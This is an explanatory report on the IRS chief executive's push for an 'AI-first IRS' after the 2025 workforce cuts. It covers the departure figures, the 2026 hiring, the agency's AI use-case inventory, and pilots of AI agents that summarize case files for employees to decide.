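# The push for an "AI-first IRS" after the 2025 staff cuts

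## What is the "AI-first IRS", and who is asking for it?

The "AI-first IRS" is Frank Bisignano's label for a US tax agency that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to get more work out of its existing employees. Bisignano is chief executive of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Treasury Department bureau that collects federal taxes. Heckman (2026) reported the push on 1 October 2026 in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, written for Government Executive, a news outlet that covers the federal civil service. According to the article's summary, the IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and its headcount has hardly changed despite more than 4,000 hires in 2026.

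The goal and the reason for it are clear enough, but the slogan alone does not show which AI systems Bisignano means or what work they would take over. The best guide is the memos, testimony and budget papers from him, his predecessor and the Treasury.

### The agency and its money

The IRS takes in tax returns, pays refunds, answers taxpayers' questions and audits some of what people and companies report. It collected about $5.1 trillion in fiscal year 2024, and tax revenue supplies about 96% of the government's funding, according to *Chief Executive Officer Frank J. Bisignano*, the agency's official biography of its CEO.

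Computers already handle much of the IRS's routine work. Bisignano told the House Ways and Means Committee on 4 March that submissions peaked at 1,200 a second on the first day of the filing season (*Written Testimony of the Honorable Frank J. Bisignano*, 2026). The agency's chief information officer, Kaschit Pandya, said that 98% of tax forms arrived electronically that season and that the "Where's My Refund?" tool handled more than 400 million inquiries (GovCIO Media, *IRS CEO Frames Agency as 'Largest Business in the World'*). About 16,000 customer service representatives deal with phone calls, letters and web chats. Anyone making promises about AI has to allow for how much of the easy work older, simpler automation already does. Employees tend to get the calls that the website could not settle and the returns that do not add up.

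In August 2022, Congress supplemented the IRS's yearly appropriations with a one-off sum of about $79.4 billion in the Inflation Reduction Act, to spend through fiscal year 2031, and then took most of it back. It rescinded about $1.4 billion in June 2023 and another $20.2 billion in March 2024. In September 2024 it barred the IRS from spending a further $20.2 billion, and in February 2026 it rescinded roughly $11.7 billion more. That leaves about $25.9 billion, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the IRS's AI by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The IRS expects to use up the last of the money in fiscal 2028, so it is re-evaluating its modernization plans, according to Government Executive's *The IRS wants to shrink its workforce by nearly 4,000* (2026). Bisignano has about a third of the original sum, some of it already spent, whereas his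 predecessor planned a digital tax agency with most of a decade's funding in prospect.

### The chief executive and his post

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named Bisignano the IRS's first chief executive in October 2025 and kept the role of commissioner for himself, as InvestmentNews' *IRS shakeup* (2025) reported. Bisignano continued to run the Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits. He had spent more than four decades in banking and payments, with leading roles at J.P. Morgan Chase, First Data and Fiserv. Bessent said Bisignano would hold both jobs because the two agencies have similar goals in technology and customer service, according to Thomson Reuters' *Treasury Taps IRS CEO as Agency Navigates Overhaul During Shutdown*.

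Bogage's *IRS chief reorganizes tax agency days before filing season*, in the Washington Post, notes that Bisignano's post does not formally exist in the agency's governing structure. The IRS had gone through six leaders before he arrived. The Senate confirmed him for Social Security but not for the IRS. Lawmakers of both parties and some IRS staff have doubted whether someone in such an unusual position can change the agency, according to the Politico article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Politico* (2026). In March 2026, GAO made eight recommendations on how the IRS should staff, record and manage its AI, and addressed them all to the Commissioner of Internal Revenue, who is formally answerable for the agency's AI. Bisignano, who is pressing for an AI-first agency, does not hold that office.

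On 20 January 2026, six days before the filing season opened, Bisignano reorganized the agency's leadership so that 16 executives reported to him. He set out the change and a list of new priorities in a letter to the agency's 74,000 employees, according to the Associated Press' *IRS head announces a shake-up* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Meet the New IRS Executives in a Shrunken Leadership Circle* notes that one newcomer, Alex Kweskin, took over human resources, the office that had carried out the 2025 cuts.

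Bisignano also told Bogage that the IRS keeps investing in technology but often fails to benefit "because someone isn't willing to let go of those two people." He did not think the agency was short of employees, and he called the opposite view obsolete. These remarks are probably the best clue to what he wants from AI. They reflect a banker's idea of productivity, in which a new system has paid for itself once the payroll is smaller.

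### From "digital-first" to "AI-first"

Most of the vocabulary was in use at the IRS before Bisignano arrived. Danny Werfel, commissioner under President Biden, published a strategic plan in April 2023 for spending the Inflation Reduction Act money and updated it a year later. Both versions included AI as a key part of becoming a "digital-first agency" and of narrowing the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay on time. Werfel's test was whether taxpayers could do everything with the IRS online if they chose to, and he compared this ideal to using an online bank, according to Thomson Reuters' *Amid Budget Cuts, AI Could Play Role in IRS Modernization*.

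Werfel differed from Bisignano on what should happen to IRS employees. In a 2024 speech to students at American University (*Commissioner Danny Werfel 1-year anniversary speech*), he argued that digital service would free employees for other work, with hours saved on the phones going to victims of identity theft and hours saved on sorting paper going to auditing the wealthy. "We will absolutely still need our employees," he said, which was easier to say because he was hiring at the time.

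The Treasury took a harder line on AI before Bisignano had the job. In August 2025, its chief information officer sent the technology chiefs of the department's bureaus a memo whose title called "Reflexive AI Usage" a baseline expectation. Under the memo, all of the department's IT organizations had to start building approved AI tools into their processes and daily operations immediately. The order covered only IT staff, but it is the earlier official policy closest in spirit to "AI-first".

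Bisignano began with the older phrase, "digital-first". In a January memo to staff, which Bogage saw, he promised "a digital-first taxpayer experience, complemented by a strong human touch" where people needed it. In March he told the House that he would make the IRS a "digital-first agency" and listed eleven priorities for 2026, including a successful filing season, a stronger management team and better collections. AI is not on the list. His written testimony mentions it only under enforcement, as a way to find high-risk areas of noncompliance and fraud and to waste fewer audits on taxpayers who have done nothing wrong. The Senate version of 15 April, the *Written testimony of the Honorable Frank J. Bisignano* (2026), repeats the list and the AI passage almost word for word, but another sentence changed. In March he had written that "modernization" was a responsibility. He then told the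 House committee in person that "modernizing" was not a word he used and that only advanced technology could transform the agency, according to a FedScoop report that the Office of Rep. Richard Neal (2026) reposted. In the April text, "transformation" replaced "modernization".

He made broader claims for AI when he spoke without a script. In March he told lawmakers that it would be "part of speeding up everything we're doing", Government Executive reported. After the filing season, at the conference where Pandya also spoke, he said the IRS would use AI on the back end, in call centers and for "client solutions", adding that "it's just modern technology." By then, as he described it, AI had spread from fraud detection to nearly the whole agency, and the October label referred to that wider ambition.

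His view of staffing did not change. "I feel good about the number of employees I have right now," he said in March (Government Executive, 2026). When a senator asked in April whether the agency was understaffed, he pointed to the speed of refunds, according to FedScoop. He told Fox Business' *IRS CEO addresses staffing concerns* that productivity and quality come "through technology". *‘Less people and better results’* (Heckman, 2026) reports that he described his goal as "creating a digital IRS" that would take pressure off the phones.

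The staff losses he was defending were large. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2026), which audits the IRS, counted 31,273 employees who left or accepted an offer to leave in the year to January 2026. TIGTA has since given him some support. It described headcount as "consistent with historical staffing", but warned that the cuts came fast and took many experienced people (Heckman, 2026, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*).

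In the agency's budget request for fiscal 2027, officials were less relaxed than its chief executive, writing that "Without modernization, the IRS would be unable to sustain performance with a reduced headcount." On this account, the present staffing is adequate only if the technology arrives on time and works well. The same request proposes to remove 4,875 more positions, saving over $777 million, and to hire 1,132 people, mostly to keep up customer service.

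### What the new label adds, and what it leaves open

"AI-first" is a claim about labor: how the IRS gets its own work done, in the audit division as much as online. It differs from "digital-first," which describes how taxpayers reach the agency and doesn't require AI. For example, a person can pay a tax bill through a website that contains no AI.

"First" could mean that employees should try an AI tool before they do a task by hand, which is roughly what Treasury asked of IT staff in its memo. It could also mean that managers should consider software before they ask for a new hire, and Bisignano's remark about letting go of "those two people" is closer to this second meaning. Both are compatible with getting more out of a workforce, and the record of 2026 does not show which one applies, since the IRS hired thousands of people in the same year that it asked Congress for a smaller payroll.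 Werfel, by then out of office, made a fair request when he told Nextgov/FCW that the IRS should publish a detailed plan showing how, when and at what cost it would make up for the staff reductions. The term "AI-first" does not specify any of those details.

The term "AI" is itself loosely defined. Federal guidance relies on a definition that Congress wrote in 2018, which covers any system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data, as well as any software agent that pursues goals by planning and acting. IRS officials told GAO that the definition kept changing. In 2023 agencies had to include every regression model, a standard statistical tool for estimating one quantity from others, in their AI inventories. In 2024 they no longer had to list every one, so a model could drop off the inventory without being changed. Bisignano has said that the IRS was using AI long before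 people called it that, which is true under the broad definition but gives little indication of what would be new.

### Three different jobs for AI

"AI-first IRS" could refer to any of three kinds of work, which roughly match the categories in the agency's AI inventory: operational efficiency, taxpayer services, and tax compliance and fraud detection. Each depends on different technology and would save labor in a different way.

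**AI could help employees work faster.** The main tool is the language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore draft, summarize and translate. Revenue agents, the employees who audit the more complex returns, can already have a model draft an audit report or a request for documents, which they then check and finish, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*. Developers can also build an AI agent by giving a language model a goal and access to other software. The AI agent then works through a series of steps, using the result of each to choose the next. It might read a taxpayer's letter, look up the account, find the matching forms and assemble a case file for an employee to decide. Employees would spend less time drafting and searching, but they would have to check the output, and if checking is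 slow, it can cancel out the time saved.

**AI could answer taxpayers' questions directly.** A chatbot does this in typed text and a voice bot does it over the phone. Simple bots match a question to a menu of prepared answers, so they are predictable but often fail to find a match. Bots built on language models write a new reply each time and can handle far more phrasings, but the reply may be fluent and wrong. Whether a bot reduces staff work depends on what the taxpayer does next. Someone who gets a usable answer at midnight may never call, while someone who gives up on the bot and waits for a person takes up as much staff time as before. A count of bot conversations doesn't show how many ended each way.

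**AI could choose whom to audit.** This is mostly an older kind of machine learning. Analysts start with past returns whose audit outcomes are known, and a program adjusts a model's weights until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. The model then produces a risk score or a recommendation for new returns, and in most cases an IRS official reviews it and decides whether to open an audit. Werfel credited models of this general kind with helping to pick 76 large partnerships, including hedge funds, for audit.

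Bessent has argued that investing in AI will be more cost-effective than hiring more agents. Tax Policy Center's *What Are The Trump Administration’s Intentions For The IRS’s Modernization?* replies that technology does not replace people, because tax experts and computer scientists have to develop and monitor it together. In audit selection, a better score can spare an auditor a pointless case, but somebody still has to examine the returns the model picks.

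## How did the IRS lose over a quarter of its staff, and why did 4,000 hires not raise the total?

The IRS had about 103,000 employees in January 2025 and about 74,000 a year later. Most who left resigned in exchange for months of paid leave, and the courts undid most of the agency's attempts to fire people. The IRS started hiring again in 2026, but roughly as many people seem to have left as joined.

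### How the staff left

President Trump froze hiring across the government when he took office and signaled that the IRS's freeze would probably outlast the others. That same month, the Office of Personnel Management offered federal employees "deferred resignation". Those who accepted kept their pay and benefits until they left, typically on 30 September 2025, or as late as December if they were about to retire. They spent most of that time on leave. At the IRS, 4,528 people took this first offer, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026), the fullest count of the departures.

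In February and March 2025 the IRS sent dismissal notices to 7,315 probationary employees, mostly recent hires who did not yet have full job protection. A federal court ruled against the dismissals, and in May the agency reinstated everyone who had not already left or agreed to leave. By January 2026 only 2,835 of the 7,315 had returned to work, and another 61 were due to return. The other 4,419, about 60% of those who received notices, had resigned or taken an incentive to leave.

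The second deferred resignation offer, which the Treasury and the IRS opened in April 2025, accounted for more than half of the 31,273 departures. Its terms matched the first, and some employees could combine it with early retirement. The IRS approved 17,115 people for the offer, though some of those working on the filing season could not start their leave until the end of June. A separate buyout of up to $25,000 drew 1,622 more. Another 8,004 resigned, retired or lost their jobs without any of these incentives, and four accepted a small third offer in the autumn.

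Bisignano told the Senate in April 2026 that 25% of the staff had taken voluntary retirement packages, FedScoop reported. By TIGTA's counts, the share who took any incentive to leave was closer to 23%. These departures were not entirely voluntary, because 3,237 of these people had already received a dismissal notice and the others knew that layoffs might follow.

Formal layoffs accounted for almost none of the loss. The IRS sent layoff notices to 294 people in three offices in April 2025, and in June it still planned to use layoffs to get below 60,000 employees, according to Nextgov's *IRS is canceling its layoff plans*. It dropped the plan in August. Its acting personnel chiefs told managers that the departures had opened potential gaps in "mission critical expertise", which the agency would fill with reassignments, outside hiring and withdrawn resignations. Of the more than 21,000 people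 on deferred resignation, the IRS invited 1,262 to come back, and 422 had done so by January.

The IRS reversed course again during the government shutdown that autumn, sending layoff notices to another 1,313 employees by TIGTA's count, or almost 1,400 according to The Tax Adviser, an accounting magazine. They included 489 people in information technology (IT) and 274 at the agency's internal training school. Court orders forced the IRS to cancel these notices, as they had the April ones.

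### Why the published figures differ

Published estimates of the loss range from 25% to 30%. They differ mostly because they cover different dates and because only some subtract new hires.

TIGTA reported in July 2025 that the IRS workforce had fallen 25% by May, from roughly 103,000 to 77,428, according to FedScoop. That count excluded people who had accepted deferred resignation, although many stayed on the payroll until the autumn. GAO's *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026) also gives a drop of about 25%, but its figure is for fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September, so it leaves out anyone who retired in the last three months of 2025.

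For the same months, January to May 2025, Nextgov reported a slightly higher count of more than 26,000 departures, also about a quarter of the staff. Government Executive's *Staff cuts, new rules and reassignments* (2026) still used that figure the following April. The figures of 27% and 28,000 come from NOTUS's *The IRS Cut Staff. Now It’s Rushing to Hire Thousands* (2026) and cover calendar 2025.

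| Published loss | People | Period | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 25,600 | January to May 2025 | Employees who had left or agreed to leave | TIGTA, via FedScoop |
| 25% | more than 25,000 | Fiscal 2025 | Employees who separated | GAO |
| 27% | 28,000 | Calendar 2025 | Employees "pushed out" | NOTUS |
| 28% | about 29,000 | January 2025 to January 2026 | Departures minus about 2,000 hires | TIGTA |
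| 30% | 31,273 | January 2025 to January 2026 | All departures | TIGTA |

TIGTA's *Major Management Challenges Facing the IRS* pairs a fall from approximately 103,000 employees to 74,000 with the figure "30 percent." The fall is 29,000 people, or 28%, so TIGTA seems to have attached the rate for all departures to the net change. The 28% figure is better for judging how much work AI would have to take over, because it measures how many fewer people the agency has. The 30% is a better guide to how much experience the agency lost.

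### An old headcount with less experience

When TIGTA says the new level is "consistent with historical staffing," it is referring fairly precisely to the level of October 2021. TIGTA noted in a memo before the 2026 filing season that the cuts had returned the workforce to that size, according to Accounting Today's *Senate Democrats, TIGTA warn about IRS tax season readiness*. The Biden administration's hiring came after that date, and the 2025 departures reversed it.

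Bisignano told the House in March that he had never found "one piece of paper" explaining why the Biden-era staffing number was right. That is a reasonable objection, but it also applies to his own number. Government Executive pointed out that the current level of around 75,000 was not based on an empirical assessment either.

The IRS is back near its 2021 size in taxpayer services but well below it in enforcement and technology. The agency's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal 2027 measures staff in full-time equivalents, each equal to one person's full-time work for a year, so its figures do not match headcounts exactly. Between fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2026, taxpayer services were expected to shrink by about 3%, from 32,025 to 31,058. Enforcement was expected to shrink by about a sixth, from 35,492 to 29,718, and technology and operations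 support by about a fifth.

The IRS also has fewer experienced staff. Almost 40% of those who left had more than 11 years' experience, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Took Big Hits as Experienced Workers Accepted DOGE Deals* (2026). TIGTA found that the IRS lost 40% of its employees aged 55 or over, about a third of its revenue agents and nearly half of its senior executives. It also lost 43% of its employees under 25, though that group was small. Meanwhile, the remaining staff had to implement more than 100 tax code changes from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025.

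### Hiring to stand still

The IRS usually hires its temporary customer service workers by the end of August and trains them by 1 January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Three Key Themes as IRS CEO Meets Lawmakers at Tax Season's End*. The hiring freeze and the shutdown disrupted that schedule in 2025. A new rule that Bisignano and the Treasury approve every job posting and every hire also disrupted it, Nextgov (2026) reported. The Treasury did not tell the IRS until January 2026 that the president's July 2025 hiring restrictions no longer applied to it, according to a letter from Bisignano reproduced in *IRS Agrees to Lift Hiring Freeze for Taxpayer Services*, from Senator Warnock's office.

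By 27 February, a month into the filing season, the function that processes tax returns still had about 1,100 of its 1,900 approved positions unfilled. The function that answers taxpayers and adjusts their accounts had about 1,200 of its 3,500 unfilled, TIGTA found.

Around that time Alex Kweskin, the IRS's head of human resources, wrote to the Treasury that "ongoing staffing shortages put the 2026 Filing Season at risk." NOTUS, which obtained the memo, reported that the IRS asked for and received special authority to hire 8,000 people quickly. Agencies with a critical hiring need or a severe shortage of candidates can get this authority, which lets them skip steps such as veterans' preference and the full rating of applicants. OPM approved it through September, and Kweskin expected the need to last at least that long.

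The agency mainly wanted to hire clerks, tax examiners, accounting technicians, tax specialists and contact representatives, who help taxpayers by phone. All of them work in Taxpayer Services, which TIGTA says lost 11,330 people in the year to January. NOTUS puts the loss at 9,000, which is close to the division's net loss after new hires. A former senior IRS official told NOTUS that the agency had lost out to employers like Amazon in earlier drives to fill such entry-level jobs.

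The 8,000 was the maximum number of hires, and the IRS seems to have made about half that many. TIGTA's figure of approximately 2,000 hires was published in June 2026 but covers hiring only up to January, so those people are already counted in the 74,000. On 1 October, Heckman reported more than 4,000 hires "this year", which could mean the calendar year or the fiscal year that had ended the day before. If it means the fiscal year, the 4,000 includes some of TIGTA's 2,000.

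The IRS does not appear to have published a count of departures for 2026. If about 4,000 people joined and the total stayed near 74,000, then about 4,000 must have left, or roughly 5% of the staff. This is a loose estimate because Heckman describes the headcount only as "mostly unchanged". A change of up to 1,000 in either direction would put departures anywhere from 3,000 to 5,000, or 4% to 7%.

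Some of the 4,000 hires may have been employees moving within the IRS, who count as hires but don't raise the total. TIGTA found that of the 2,287 people hired into Taxpayer Services between September 2025 and January 2026, 590 already worked elsewhere in the agency. If the same proportion held among the 4,000, only about 3,000 came from outside the IRS, and about 3,000 departures would have been enough to offset them.

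Seasonal work also complicates the estimate. In a December 2025 letter, a group of senators including Warren and King cited a news report that the IRS was looking for seasonal recruits after withdrawing full-time offers. If many of the 4,000 hires were seasonal, some of the departures were temporary jobs ending on schedule, and fewer permanent employees quit than the 5% suggests. The published totals do not separate seasonal from permanent staff. On any of these assumptions, people left far more slowly than in 2025, and the hires did not raise the total because they replaced people who had left.

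### Specialists in entry-level jobs

The IRS could not hire fast enough, so it also reassigned existing staff. On 22 February 2026, it required 1,173 employees from other divisions to work in Taxpayer Services for 120 days. Hundreds came from human resources, and a week later former IT staff were told they would be moved too, according to Government Executive (2026). Nextgov reported that some of the displaced employees had been on the payroll without assignments since December, and one said that many of them lacked the knowledge to do the new job well. In Bloomberg Government's *IRS Workforce Surge a ‘Red Flag’ for Filing Season, Union Says*, the president of their union, Doreen Greenwald, put the number of reassigned staff at about 1,500 and called the moves a "red flag" for the filing season.

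Emails to the affected staff said they would research records to reply to taxpayers' inquiries or analyze returns to help correct accounts, but would not answer phones. More than half of the 1,173 held grades 13 to 15 on the federal pay scale, which are typical of supervisors and senior specialists, while contact representatives are usually at grades 5 to 9. The reassigned employees kept their salaries, so the IRS was paying specialists' wages for entry-level work.

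The IRS extended most of the assignments by another 120 days in June. Joseph Ziegler, one of the officials in charge, told the employees they could not return to their old jobs, and Kweskin said they were free to apply for other openings or leave, NOTUS reported. Several suspected the agency wanted them to quit, which would spare it the complications of a layoff. In a statement to The Washington Times (2026), the IRS defended the moves as a way to keep the filing season running smoothly and said its backlog from earlier years had shrunk by nearly 20%. It has since announced a "One IRS Initiative" to train employees to help out in other functions. TIGTA describes the initiative's results as unknown.

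The headcount reflects none of this, because a systems analyst who now corrects tax accounts is still one employee. A flat total can therefore hide a large shift of people out of technology and administration. A cut job also doesn't always mean a departure. Heckman (2026), in *‘A team without a game plan.’*, reported on 20 November that an IRS executive had told staff about the loss of some 1,400 IT jobs. The executive attributed the loss to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The people affected were still at the agency, waiting to learn what they would do next.

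### The senators' inquiry

Kweskin's memo became a political problem for Bisignano because of what he said publicly after it went out. He told a House committee that he felt good about his staffing, told Fox Business that there was "no staffing shortage", and reportedly told a meeting on Capitol Hill in May that he had "zero staffing concerns". On 22 July 2026, Elizabeth Warren and 13 other Democratic senators sent him a letter asking whether he had misled Congress and whether he had read the memo before he testified (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They reminded him that knowingly making a materially false statement to Congress can bring penalties, and asked for answers by 5 August.

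An agency spokesperson responded publicly in FedScoop's *Senate Dems say IRS chief may have ‘misled’ Congress on staffing answers*, citing a "historically successful filing season" in which average refunds rose by 11% and accusing Warren of a "fixation on the headcount" at the expense of results. The spokesperson did not explain the memo, and Bisignano does not appear to have published a written answer to the senators' questions.

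Larger refunds are poor evidence that the agency had enough staff. In his message introducing the IRS's budget request, Bisignano himself had linked the expected rise in refunds to the 2025 tax cuts.

The legal threat to him still looks weak, because feeling good about a number is an opinion and he made his most direct denial on television. He may also have meant that about 74,000 people were enough in total, even if particular jobs were vacant. It is harder to believe that he did not know about the shortages, since he had to approve every hire and the IRS was asking for permission to make 8,000 of them.

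### The payroll planned for 2027

Even so, the IRS's fiscal 2027 request would reduce the jobs that Congress funds through yearly appropriations from 59,880 to 56,137 full-time equivalents. That net loss of 3,743 is the source of headlines about "nearly 4,000" fewer staff. Other money pays for thousands more jobs, so neither total is comparable with the headcount of 74,000.

Across all funding sources, the request would cut full-time equivalents from 70,829 to 69,031, or by about 1,800, less than half the headline figure. The two figures differ because the IRS plans to fund 8,388 full-time equivalents from user fees, after budgeting for none in fiscal 2026. That would more than offset the roughly 5,900 it would stop funding from the Inflation Reduction Act. Enforcement would take the largest cut, about 1,100, while technology and operations support would stay almost level.

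The IRS expects to complete the staff reductions by the end of fiscal 2027, and is counting on modernization to make up for them.

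## Which AI systems does the IRS use, and what work do they take off employees?

The IRS lists well over a hundred uses of AI, but at the last detailed count, in June 2025, most were still in development. Those in operation mainly sort tax returns, answer simple questions and help with office work. Most of the AI agents meant to prepare a whole case for an employee to decide are still being tested. The IRS does not appear to have published measurements of how much time any of its AI saves.

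### From 10 use cases to "hundreds"

The IRS counts its AI in "use cases", meaning single applications of AI to one business need. It reported 10 in August 2022. By June 2025, according to GAO, its internal inventory listed 126, with 77 (61%) in development and 49 in operation.

The number of AI projects at the IRS grew less than the official count, because the first list was far from complete. GAO found 43 use cases that the IRS had started before August 2022 but did not add to its inventory until 2023 or later. Of the 126 on the June 2025 list, 84 had begun in the previous three years and 42 were older, including two from 2008. The number of projects therefore roughly tripled in three years, not counting any that the IRS dropped, while the official count rose more than twelvefold.

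In June 2025 the IRS marked 65 of the 126 use cases in its inventory as exempt from public lists: 46 as sensitive, 10 as research projects and nine as both. Agencies may leave a use case off these lists if its details would reveal how they enforce the law. GAO (2026) published details of 57 of the remaining 61 in a companion to its main report.

The Treasury's public inventory, released in January 2026, also has 61 IRS entries, up from 49 a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. The matching totals are a coincidence, since only 25 of the 61 use cases that the IRS could have published in June appear on the January list. The other 36 January entries are presumably new, renamed or newly released. IRS officials told GAO that some of the missing June use cases were left off at the request of the Treasury or of the managers who run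 them. The rise from 49 to 61 is a poor measure of growth because the entries change so much between lists.

*IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026), a September article about a new TIGTA report, gives the most recent and vaguest figure, saying that the IRS was putting AI to "hundreds of uses". Taken literally, that means at least 200, almost 60% more than in June 2025. The figure does not separate the tools employees already have from those developers are still building.

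### What the tools are for

The manager responsible for each use case assigns it to efficiency, compliance or taxpayer services. GAO divided the efficiency group into the first seven rows below. The figures are for June 2025.

| Kind of work | In development | In operation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: automation | 15 | 3 | Summarizing meetings, translating, reviewing résumés |
| Efficiency: chatbots for employees | 6 | 3 | Answering questions about IT or benefits |
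| Efficiency: data insights | 6 | 3 | Predicting how many employees will leave |
| Efficiency: IT modernization | 6 | 1 | Explaining and rewriting old computer code |
| Efficiency: IT security | 5 | 3 | Spotting unusual activity by users of IRS systems |
| Efficiency: digitalization | 4 | 0 | Extracting data from scanned paper forms |
| Efficiency: setting priorities | 3 | 1 | Ranking returns by risk of noncompliance |
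| Tax compliance and fraud detection | 25 | 18 | Scoring returns for audit or investigation |
| Taxpayer services | 7 | 17 | Answering taxpayers by phone or chat |
| **Total** | **77** | **49** | |

The efficiency group matters most to Bisignano's plan because it covers the IRS's internal work. It is the largest group and the least finished, with 14 of its 59 use cases in operation. Taxpayer services is the smallest group, but 17 of its 24 use cases are in operation. More than half of the 24 are voice bots and chatbots.

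"In development" covers everything from an approved idea to a nearly finished product. Of the 70 unfinished use cases in efficiency and compliance, 17 had just started, the IRS was buying or building 40, and 13 had reached the last stage before regular use.

### Why the count says little about hours saved

The inventory counts every use case as one, however much work it does. A meeting summarizer could save thousands of people a little time. The chatbot that explains cryptocurrency transactions to criminal investigators can only help a small group, though it might save each of them more.

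Some of the tools do not replace any work employees were doing. Two of the security tools look for suspicious behavior by people using IRS computers. This may be well worth doing, but it adds work for officials, who have to review whatever the software flags.

The inventory also does not reliably show how many separate tools exist or whether they will last. One entry covers both a program that translates code into another programming language and a chatbot that answers questions about the code. More than a quarter of the entries do not state any expected benefit. By September 2025 the IRS had retired two of its tools for modernizing old code and two of its six tools for extracting data from paper forms. The agency had expected its code tools to reduce its need for staff who know old programming languages and to bring modernization forward by as much as several years.

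### How a suspicious return becomes a case

The clearest public description of an IRS agent at work comes from Jim Clifford, who directs return integrity and compliance services in the division that serves taxpayers. He described it on 13 November 2026 at a conference on government services and in an interview afterwards, which Bracken (2026), in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, reported. The process has five steps:

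1. Machine-learning models look for anomalies in tax returns. The IRS already does this.
2. The IRS sorts the flagged returns into what Clifford called "buckets" and compares them with other data, to judge whether the risk of identity theft or fraud is high. This step also exists.
3. The taxpayer writes back to the IRS. At present, employees organize the correspondence and read through the pages.
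4. An AI agent would read the reply, summarize it and build the case file. This is the part that the IRS is piloting.
5. An employee receives the file and makes the decision. Clifford said that judgments would stay with people.

Clifford had no date for deploying the agent. He said the IRS would extend it to other areas once tests showed that it works.

Clifford considers the agency "pretty good at" detecting fraud when a return arrives, and wants the agent for the clerical work that follows. That seems the right place to look for savings, because better detection can increase that work. Each flagged return may bring in another letter for someone to read. He also said that the IRS is "99% accurate" at stopping attempted identity-theft refund fraud. That figure does not measure how many honest taxpayers the models flag by mistake, and staff have to handle those people's replies too.

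Two other fraud tools already go further than Clifford's agent would. GAO found that they make a decision without a person reviewing it first. One pauses a refund when a return may involve identity theft, and an employee then examines the risk factors and decides whether to pay. The other fully takes over from employees the decision whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had earlier flagged as at risk of identity theft.

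### What faster reading would be worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a fraud case takes an employee two hours, including one hour spent reading what the taxpayer sent. The IRS has not published actual figures. If the AI agent's summary halves the reading time, the case takes 90 minutes, and the employee can finish four cases in six hours instead of three.

More generally, let *r* be the share of the employee's time on a case that goes to reading, *s* the share of that reading time the agent saves, and *c* the time the employee spends checking the agent's work, as a share of the original time on the case. The agent then multiplies the employee's capacity by 1 / (1 − *rs* + *c*). In the example, *r* and *s* are both one half and *c* is zero, which gives 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33.

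The result depends heavily on *c*. If checking the summary takes 10 minutes, the case takes 100 minutes and the gain falls to 20%; if it takes 30 minutes, there is no gain. An employee who is about to refuse someone a refund has good reason to check, and the surest way to find omissions is to read the letter. A summary that gave the page number for each fact would be quicker to verify, but omissions would still be hard to spot.

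Even an agent that did all of the reading perfectly could at most double the number of cases, because the other hour of work would remain.

The employees who remained after the 2025 cuts would have to produce about 39% more on average to do the work of the old staff. A gain of a third across every job in the agency would fall slightly short of that, and Clifford's pilot covers only one part of one kind of case.

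### Agentforce and the other agents

The IRS began using Agentforce, an AI agent product from the software company Salesforce, in 2025, according to Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents*. The article describes a rollout in three offices: the Office of Chief Counsel, which employs the agency's lawyers; the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps people who cannot resolve a problem with the IRS through the usual channels; and the Office of Appeals, which settles disputes outside court.

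All three offices handle long case files, and Agentforce's first tasks there are summarizing cases and searching for information. It is not allowed to make final decisions or pay out money, according to Paul Tatum, the Salesforce executive who announced the rollout. Employees would therefore spend less time reading and searching files but would still do the legal work and approve the result. Tatum said it was meant to help overworked staff process requests faster. He did not say how much faster, although a good figure would have helped Salesforce sell the product.

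Rob Fitzpatrick, a senior lawyer in Chief Counsel with 38 years at the IRS, told Axios that he at first resisted using AI but came to think it would be "negligence" not to, because the IRS has to compete with private law firms. On that view, part of the benefit would be stronger cases, which would not reduce payroll. He also thought the layoffs probably had causes other than AI.

It is unclear how much of this work needs an agent, since an ordinary language model can summarize a file in a single step. FedScoop reported that the Treasury's January 2026 inventory identifies only two IRS tools as agentic, and Agentforce is not one of them. Agentforce may appear under another description, or the IRS may have left it off the public list.

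Both agentic tools on the list were still awaiting deployment. One checks the code that sets up the agency's cloud systems, looking for security problems and policy violations, and writes up its findings for employees to review. The other decides where to send scanned taxpayer mail.

The mail tool would take over a job that clerks do by hand, and the inventory lists fewer bottlenecks and errors among the tool's benefits. But it can only route scanned documents, and by 6 December 2025 the IRS's contractors had digitized just 4% of the 10.7 million individual income tax returns filed on paper, according to FedScoop's *IRS faces inventory backlog, IT project delays this filing season, watchdog says*.

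### Taxpayer 360

Taxpayer 360 would give assistors, the employees who answer taxpayers' calls and work on their accounts, a single view of a taxpayer's account and AI tools to help resolve problems. With the single view, assistors would spend less time searching while callers wait and would be less likely to need a second call.

The system was behind schedule at the start of 2026. In a January memo, TIGTA blamed the delay on the government shutdown and the diversion of resources to other work, FedScoop reported. Employees in the pilot had found bugs and other faults that the IRS had to fix before a larger release. The IRS aimed to make the system available to at least 5,000 assistors by September 2026.

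That date fell after the 2026 filing season, so a full release would have come too late for the year's busiest months. The target also covered fewer than a third of the roughly 16,000 customer service representatives. The IRS does not appear to have announced whether it met the target. If it did, the 2027 filing season will be the system's first large test.

Much of the time saved may have little to do with AI. Putting an account's records on one screen mostly requires connecting databases, and it would help assistors even without a language model. If calls get shorter, the IRS will have to separate the effect of the combined records from that of the language model before crediting AI.

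### Everyday tools

The rest of the efficiency group is mostly office software. Some IRS officials can use Microsoft Teams to summarize their meetings. Two chatbots answer employees' questions about IT, and a third answers questions about employment benefits and similar matters. The procurement office has a tool that helps check contract records against policy, and another unit is developing a tool to find qualified candidates among job applications.

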